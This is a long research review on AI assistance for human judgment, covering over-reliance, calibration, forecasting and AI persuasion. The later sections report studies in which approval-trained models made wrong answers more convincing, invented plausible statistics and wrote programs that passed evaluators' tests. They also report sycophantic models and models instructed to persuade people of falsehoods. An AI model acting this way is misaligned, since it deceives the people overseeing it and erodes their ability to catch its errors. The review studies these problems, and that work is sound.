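The last two columns measure over-reliance and under-reliance. Raters over-rely on an AI when they follow it even though it is wrong. Jain and colleagues counted over-reliance as any significant drop below unassisted accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy on those sentences fell by about 16 points (p < .001). Raters under-rely when they reject correct advice. Raters who saw the full output still got 14% of the sentences the AI got right wrong, and those who saw only search results and evidence got 21% wrong.

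Under the condition at the start of this section, showing raters the full output added 8.9 points (0.605 × 14.7) to their overall accuracy through cases where the AI was right and subtracted about 6.5 through cases where it was wrong. The net gain of 2.4 points was not significant. Showing only the evidence added just 4.8 points where the AI was right, but raters also did slightly better where it was wrong, so no loss offset the gain. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. For example, an AI could show Ann the correct spending totals for Massachusetts and still conclude that Romney's claim was true. If she saw only the totals, she could reach the right answer.

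Showing raters only the AI's verdict did not cause significant over-reliance, but adding a confidence score did (p = .042). Debate did not cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read as any other group and ignored it. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The 6-point gain from quotations had a p-value of .023 and was the only significant improvement among nine types of assistance. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be nearly one in five.

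Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw its verdicts and reasoning still over-relied on them. Every type of assistance also made people slower, and raters who saw only search results took longest. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging with an AI that was usually right, likewise concludes that meaningful help is hard to provide.

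### How the benefit faded with practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with search results and evidence and let all earlier participants return. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study and 2 percentage points above sending the uncertain sentences to unassisted people.

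It is doubtful how much of those 2 points came from the evidence, because many of the raters who saw it had done the task before, while the 89.3% came from the first wave of ratings, when people were new to it. In a third wave, unassisted raters with more practice were individually right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Returning raters who saw the evidence scored 75.1%, only a point higher than the unassisted raters in the third wave.

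The third wave also tested assistance directly among the more practised raters:

| How the uncertain sentences were settled | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI's own verdict | 87.7% |
| Unassisted people | 90.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| People with the AI's full output except its confidence | 89.3% |
| People with the AI's full output, including its confidence | 88.9% |

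Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output with confidence lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). But routing gained 2.6 points over the AI alone, more than with beginners. For a company with a stable team of raters, these results favour spending money on practice and routing before building an assistant. The researchers suggest that more skilled raters may need a different kind of help, such as an assistant that teaches them.

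### Broader tests in 2026

Two studies in 2026 tried routing and assistance on a much wider range of tasks, and routing worked far less well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) covered questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing method reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over GPT-5-mini from chance.

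In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people (62.5%) and Sonnet (65.3%) were almost equally accurate, which should have better suited routing questions between them. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right source would have given 78.0% accuracy. The paper tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters. Even choosing the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results gave an average accuracy 0.3 points below that of the better source.

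The routing formula helps to explain the difference from the Google DeepMind study. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, unassisted people scored 28.4% and the model 37.7%, so sending all those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. GPT-5-mini's confidence was also a poor guide to its errors. On deception, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was about 50%, which means that confidence was useless for telling them apart. In the other study, the chance was 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini.

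The two studies disagree about whether candidate answers do harm. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but there was none by Jain and colleagues' measure, because people did not become less accurate where the model was wrong.

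With three candidates from Sonnet, however, people's accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This happened even though the researchers had shuffled the candidates and hidden the AI's confidence to prevent it. When the AI's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying and 16% on a set about values. They may have found the AI's first choice the most plausible even without knowing its rank.

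Part of the loss came from the assistant's inability to search the web, which the AI used for comparison could do. On one set of 300 factual questions, the candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Without that set, they would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of lowering it by 0.8. On a set of questions about bias and fairness, both candidate answers and subtasks raised accuracy by more than 30 points, so the average effect over many tasks is a poor guide to the effect on any one of them.

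Dividing questions into subtasks had equally uneven results. Xu and colleagues had people answer only the subtasks GPT-5-mini was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 on factual searches, fell by 42 on graduate-level science and didn't change on deception. The test had only 122 questions across eight datasets, so a few answers could have changed any of these figures. Accuracy on deception may not have improved because the subtasks didn't address it. When a chatbot gave suspicious gardening advice, for example, the model divided the question into subtasks about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the chatbot was deceiving its user.

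In the other study, the AI filled in so many of the subtasks that it left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. This may be why people copied the AI's mistakes. On the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They also became worse at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents, with accuracy falling from 89.7% to 84.9%, though they got better at recognising safe ones. That kind of help raised accuracy overall, but an overseer whose job is to stop unsafe plans would be better off without it.

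Both 2026 studies recruited ordinary people online, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts might do quite differently on specialist questions. Neither study tested giving people search results and quotations without an answer, the design that worked best for Jain and colleagues, so the evidence for it still comes from one task and one assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends testing this design more widely, along with having people record their own answer before they see any advice. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier experiments that support having people answer first, in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem.

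## Does AI assistance make people's confidence better calibrated?

AI assistance often makes people more accurate, but there is little evidence that it makes their confidence better calibrated, and it can make them overconfident. In a November 2026 experiment, novices became better calibrated only after practising with an underconfident AI. Well-calibrated probabilities from the same AI did not improve their calibration. In forecasting, AI systems now do about as well as expert humans on short-term questions, so people's job is increasingly to choose the questions and decide how much to trust the answers.

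### More often right, and more overconfident

Suppose Ann judges 100 claims like Romney's. Working alone, she gets 60 right and is 65% sure of each verdict. With an AI's help, she gets 70 right, but its fluent explanations leave her 90% sure of each verdict.

| | Right verdicts | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 60% | 65% | 0.2425 |
| Ann with the AI | 70% | 90% | 0.25 |
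| Ann with the AI, if she were calibrated | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |

Ann is right more often with the AI, but her Brier score is slightly worse, and no better than if she had answered 50% to everything. How much harm this does depends on how her verdicts are used. If an editor orders a second check on any verdict she gives with less than 85% confidence, all 40 of the mistakes she makes alone will be checked, but none of the 30 she makes with the AI will be.

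AI advice can change both people's answers and their confidence, and confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. People may feel surer because they have read more, spent longer on the question, or seen the AI give the same answer. That agreement is weak evidence if the AI learned the same misconception from the same sources. After the debates and consultancies described earlier, people's confidence rose whether or not their accuracy did.

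### A deliberately bad forecasting assistant

Forecasting is a good test of AI assistance because nobody can look up the answer, and forecasts can later be checked against what happened. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea. Each of three groups could consult a different chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptionally accurate forecasting record). A second had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

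The table shows the average error, in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. Lower is better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, deliberately overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The bad assistant reduced people's error by 28% and the good one by 24%, although the bad assistant's own forecasts were less accurate on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471%, while the good assistant overestimated it by 20%.

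One question, about the computing speed of the bitcoin network, explains much of this. Many participants seem to have had no idea of the scale or to have confused the speed with bitcoin's price. The median answer was about 100,000 times higher in the group with the bad assistant. That assistant's own estimate was 57% too high, but such an estimate can still help somebody who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of thousands. Without that question, the good assistant did better, but the bad one still beat the control. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty may itself have made people think harder. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), points out that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

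The experiment also didn't measure calibration, because participants gave a single number for each quantity without stating how sure they were. An overconfident assistant might have improved their guesses while making their confidence less well calibrated. The control group had a chatbot too, so the results can't show how people would have done without AI.

### AI forecasters against expert humans

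GPT-4 Turbo is far behind current systems. Metaculus, a website for forecasting public events, has been comparing AI bots with its best human forecasters, called Pros, since 2024. In spring 2026, ten Pros and ten leading bots forecast the same 99 questions, and Metaculus combined each team's forecasts into one. If the bots gave probability b to something that then happened, and the Pros gave it p, the bots scored

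100 ln(b / p)

A score of −20 means, for example, that the bots gave an event a 57% chance when the Pros gave it 70%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
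| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the last figure. Neither of the 2026 differences was statistically significant, though the samples were too small to show that the teams are equal. The best individual forecasters were still human, with nine of the ten Pros beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer. But the Pros had three days per question and could see each other's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half.

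These scores are relevant to calibration because they heavily penalize confident errors. A bot team with badly calibrated probabilities could match the Pros only if it were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions cover only about the next four months.

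The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters is less certain. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for it in 2024, and the institute extrapolated from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using this 2024 baseline, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Dominus (2026) raises a separate problem with the questions taken from prediction markets. Forecasters were given the current market price for these questions, and no entrant reliably beat it after correction for the number of tests, so a system could rank highly by staying close to that price.

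### What can a person still add?

A person can improve on a better forecaster if her mistakes are different. Suppose an AI's forecasts of some quantity have a typical (root mean square) error of a, a person's have a typical error of b, and the correlation between their errors is r. The average of the two forecasts then has a typical error of

½ √(a² + b² + 2rab)

If a person's errors are uncorrelated with the AI's, averaging their estimates is more accurate than using the AI's alone as long as the person's typical error is less than 73% larger than the AI's. This limit falls to 30% when the correlation is 0.5, and to 11% when it is 0.8. People who have read the same news as the AI, or who consulted it first, tend to make errors that are highly correlated with the AI's, so including their estimates tends to improve accuracy little.

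The same thing can happen to a crowd whose members all consult one assistant. Excluding the bitcoin question, Schoenegger and colleagues' bad assistant made individuals more accurate on average but raised the error of the group's median forecast from 0.15 to 0.28. Across all six questions, the median forecast improved, so the experiment is inconclusive.

In practice, the gains have been hard to find. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested how well people and models predicted the outcomes of new ventures. No average of a human's and a model's predictions beat the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weighted average might do better than a simple one, but the weights have to be estimated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that earlier theory assumed those parameters were known, and examines how uncertainty makes it harder to improve on the human alone.

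Averaging finished forecasts also doesn't closely resemble working together. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for pairing superforecasters with AI, which these results neither support nor rule out. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied live collaboration in 12 teams of three people without AI and 14 with it. Some people adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. The study attributes the teams' performance to people's own abilities rather than the model's benchmark scores. But the 14 teams were split among four models, and three or four teams per model are too few to rule out a difference between models.

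The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes a different division of labour in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, so he thinks the open question is how much human supervision it still needs. Among other flaws, he says the AI can't read some web pages, misses connections and is too confident in its own reasoning. A supervisor who knows the subject might catch some of these flaws.

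People also have to choose the questions, and AI may be weakest on the most useful ones. A governor wants to know how a tax cut would affect spending, not only whether spending will fall. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post thought AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters.

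### How a miscalibrated AI improved calibration

A supervisor who decides how far to trust an AI needs to be calibrated herself. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can learn this by watching an AI. The 300 participants, all novices, looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The experiment had three phases:

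1. They judged 100 images and learned the truth after each one.
2. They judged 100 images and saw the AI's prediction after each one, instead of the truth.
3. They judged 120 new images with no AI and no feedback, for a possible bonus that depended on their Brier score.

Three groups saw the same AI's predictions, which were right about 94% of the time, in different forms. The first group saw the original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate system because the researchers had trained it to imitate human probability judgements. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, over 80% of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

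The table shows people's calibration error, which is the (q − p)² term of the Brier score averaged over the different probabilities they gave. An error of zero means perfect calibration.

| What people saw in the second phase | Calibration error before | Calibration error afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | essentially unchanged |
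| Yes-or-no predictions | 0.067 | essentially unchanged |

Participants were far too confident at first. According to the researchers' fitted model, and setting aside a slight general bias, cells that participants rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts only about 65% of the time. After practice with the cautious AI, this rose to about 77%, so participants were still overconfident, but much less so.

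The result makes sense because the right level of confidence depends on how accurate the judge is. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be about 94% sure on average. A novice who is right 70% of the time and copies that confidence has a calibration error of (0.94 − 0.70)², or about 0.058. If she copies an overcautious AI that is 80% sure, her error is 0.01. The overcautious AI's confidence was too low for its own accuracy but happened to be closer to the novices' accuracy.

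People seem to have learned to be less sure in general, rather than to recognise which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by about three to four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them. The cautious group also didn't become clearly better than the others at separating blasts from other cells. General caution would not suit everyone, since an expert who is right 94% of the time would become worse calibrated if she learned to report 80% confidence.

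The improvement persisted after the AI was removed, but this was measured only within a single session, which typically took about 50 minutes. Nobody has tested whether it would last until the next day or carry over to another task. The experiment also had no group that practised without AI and no group that was simply warned to be less certain, so either of these simpler approaches might work as well.

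The same mechanism could also harm calibration. The paper cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's average confidence, and the majority, who were already overconfident, became worse calibrated. The recalibrated AI didn't have that effect on the novices here, perhaps because they were already about as extreme as they could get.

### How people read an AI's certainty

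Most chatbots don't show a probability, so users have to infer the AI's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Its 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which participants could not see. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

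Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated AI models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. People were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would have been using the models' internal confidence. Both problems shrank when the wording of the explanations matched that confidence, so that explanations for low-confidence answers opened with an expression of doubt. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

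People may not overestimate chatbots' accuracy by the same amount in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Somebody used to a more reliable chatbot would expect too much. The comparisons between long and short explanations, or between doubtful and confident ones, don't depend on the choice of questions in the same way.

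Matching a model's words to its internal confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that even the larger models were systematically overconfident. Both papers tested models that are now old. People can also give a confidence number too much weight, as fact-checkers did when they saw an AI's confidence next to its verdict.

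### Do AI users overestimate themselves?

Working with an AI can also distort people's view of their own work. When Ann struggles with a budget table, the difficulty is a sign that she may be wrong. If an AI gives her a fluent answer at once, she doesn't get that sign. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this pattern, especially among novices, and links heavy or unreflective AI use to poorer self-monitoring and calibration. Because it is a review of negative effects, it isn't a balanced sample of the evidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also argues that AI use can separate how well people do from how well they think they did, citing a study by Fernandes and colleagues titled "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser".

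People also misjudge how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions, which included sums such as 27 + 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. This matters for supervision plans that rely on people to use AI only when they need it, because those plans assume people can tell when they need it.

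### A calibrated AI or a calibrated pair?

When a person makes the final decision, the calibration of the person and the AI together is a better target than the AI's alone, because the person acts on her own confidence. Suppose an AI is 80% sure of its answers and right 80% of the time, but its confident prose leaves Ann 95% sure of them. Together they are overconfident by 15 percentage points, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated. When software acts directly on the AI's number, for example to decide which cases to send to a person, the AI's own calibration matters instead.

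It is safer to keep the AI's real probability accurate and available, and to change the wording or train the users, than to alter the displayed number to offset a user's bias. If the AI displayed 65% so that Ann ended up at 80%, another user who took the 65% at face value would be 15 points too cautious, and Ann may learn to read the display differently. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* similarly allows a deliberately cautious display for teaching, but only if users know about it and can still see the model's calibrated probability.

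Calibrating an AI requires questions with known answers from the subject where people will use it, since Afrin and Shihab showed that a correction fitted on another subject can make the probabilities worse. To calibrate a person and an AI together, developers also need people to answer those questions. The users should state a probability before and after they see the AI's output, and some should work without it, so that the developer can separate the effect of the assistance from that of practice. Each user needs to answer many questions, since even a hundred answers given at 80% confidence leave that user's accuracy uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

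Perfectly calibrated answers can still be uninformative, so developers should choose the design that gives the human-AI pair the best Brier score, and also report its calibration error. In the example at the start of this section, the calibration error would have revealed that Ann was overconfident by 20 points, whereas her accuracy alone would have shown only a ten-point improvement.

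## When does AI assistance mislead the people it is meant to help?

AI assistance misleads people when it makes wrong answers convincing and people have no way of finding out that the answers are wrong. In a 2024 experiment, training models on human approval raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In one set of 2026 experiments, an AI persuaded people more easily when it argued for the truth, by about ten points, but this advantage almost disappeared when people were unsure of their own answer. People in the same experiments learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they were told the right answers afterwards.

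### Mistakes, approval and persuasion

Suppose an AI tells Ann that Romney did cut spending. The AI may have misread the budget, its developers may have trained it on ratings from people who liked confident answers, or a campaign may have instructed it to defend Romney. Ann could read the same words in all three cases, but each case needs a different safeguard.

| Why the AI is wrong | Which errors reach the user | Safeguards that address the cause |
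|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Errors wherever the AI's knowledge is weak, some of them easy to spot | Better models, accurate confidence, sources the user can check |
| Training for approval | Mostly errors that raters tend to miss | Training on verified answers, audits by experts with plenty of time |
| Instructions to persuade | Errors and omissions that all favour one side | Models that refuse to mislead, an adviser for the other side |

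People can over-rely on an AI even when its mistakes are honest, as fact-checkers did when they followed an AI's wrong verdicts. The other two causes can do more damage because they make the AI more likely to produce errors that people accept.

People find it hard to tell a mistaken AI from a deceptive one. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some students talked to an AI that was instructed to argue for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row. The students learned the right answer each time, so they knew the AI was unreliable. Afterwards, they rated the likelihood that the AI had made errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that somebody had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9.

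### What training on approval did in 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are very weak by current standards, so the experiment is now mainly useful for demonstrating the mechanism.

In the question-answering task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes, too little to read it all. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The question-answering task had 35 evaluators, who were experienced readers, and the programming task had ten, who were students who knew Python. Both groups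 earned more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

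| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

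Approval rose although the models' answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of questions with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

After training, the models' wrong answers were more convincing. Before training, a model's argument might start out supporting one answer and end up supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics were more believable. Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

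The evaluators put in no less effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions answered by either version of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

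A safeguard against one kind of deception may miss another. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from a model that had undergone approval training.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human evaluators and current models. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the experiment to illustrate a mathematical theory of how flawed rewards can cause sudden changes in behaviour, so it isn't independent evidence. In the closest recent result, the debate-training experiment of August 2026, a model without a critic learned to win an AI judge's approval with fake comments. We therefore don't know how large the effect on people would be today. Current models make fewer errors on tasks like these, but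 they also write more convincingly.

### Telling users what they already believe

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when the facts contradict them. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy often gets worse after training on human preferences. If raters prefer answers that accept the premise of their question, training rewards the model for agreeing, even with false premises. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model endorsed even users' grandiose claims.

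A sycophantic AI can mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in which evidence people see. In its experiment, people tried to discover a rule about numbers with an AI's help. A sycophantic AI offers examples that fit the user's current guess, so the user never sees one that would disprove it. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first round and the third, a small effect. People who were given random examples of the true rule saw numbers that their guess couldn't explain. If Ann tells an AI that she believes Romney, it could likewise give her only the inflation-adjusted figures.

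Asking users what they want may not reveal the problem. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that people often say they want truthfulness from AI, but may prefer something else when they use it.

### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. They also measured how accurate the AI's claims were, which is relevant here because changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily mislead them.

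In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

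Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than facts, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average.

The models were less accurate when they made more factual claims. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore led to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

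The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the claims were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Persuasion also rose with the number of claims across the whole study, but once the researchers controlled for that number, false claims gave no extra benefit.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen online workers, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an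 AI gave about 15p more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

The AI's lead came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods.

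Participants could hardly tell when an AI or a human was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But most of the persuasion had worn off by a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

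### Do true claims have an advantage?

If people were much easier to persuade of true claims than false ones, AI persuasion would tend to make them more accurate. The best-known evidence for this hope is a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and others, in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The study didn't test whether an AI could increase such beliefs equally well.

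In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. Fact-checks classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | Claims for the theory that were false |
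|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, neither side had a consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, people even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it. But with the first model in the table, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People were also much more willing to post against a theory after hearing it criticised than to post in favour of one after hearing it defended.

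Jones and colleagues found that AI was modestly more persuasive when it argued for the right answer to questions about physics, probability and logic. When an AI disagreed with someone, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 71% if it was arguing for the wrong one (p = .011). These figures combine 677 conversations from four experiments, leaving out those in which the AI's track record could have distorted the comparison.

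The advantage depended on how sure people were to begin with. In the researchers' fitted model, it was about one point for someone with 50% confidence in her answer and 17 points for someone with 90%. Most of the difference arose because people who were confident and right were harder to talk out of their answer. This may explain why Costello and colleagues, who deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about, found no consistent advantage. The pattern is also a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for questions that supervisors can't confidently answer.

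A ten-point advantage makes little difference to when an AI is worth consulting. Suppose Ann is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability r, their errors are unrelated, and talking to an AI that agrees with her changes nothing. Using the two rates above, the conversation makes her more accurate on average only if

0.81 r(1 − p) > 0.71 p(1 − r)

If the two rates were equal, the AI would have to be more accurate than Ann (r > p). If Ann is right 70% of the time, the truth's advantage lowers the accuracy the AI needs from 70% to about 67%.

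In the last of the four experiments, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth, compared with 33% when they argued for a falsehood. People seem to be worse than AI at defending wrong answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) similarly reports that both models it tested misled people more effectively than paid human persuaders.

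These experiments suggest that a person who hears only one side can't rely on noticing a lie herself. None of them gave the AI an opponent, so they don't test the assumption behind debate, that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

### Why a benefit measured today may not last

Most experiments on AI assistance measure how well people do with a fixed AI. If developers then train the AI on the same people's verdicts, its effect on them can change even if its accuracy doesn't.

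Suppose an AI is right on 70% of questions. Its advice raises Ann's accuracy by 10 points on those questions and lowers it by 10 points on the others, so she gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points overall. Developers then train the AI on approval from people like Ann, and they see only that approval goes up. The AI is still right 70% of the time, but its wrong answers are now more convincing and lower her accuracy by 25 points instead of 10. Her overall change is now 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 25 = −0.5 points. In each of Wen and colleagues' three tests, the rise in wrong answers accepted was larger than this extra 15 points.

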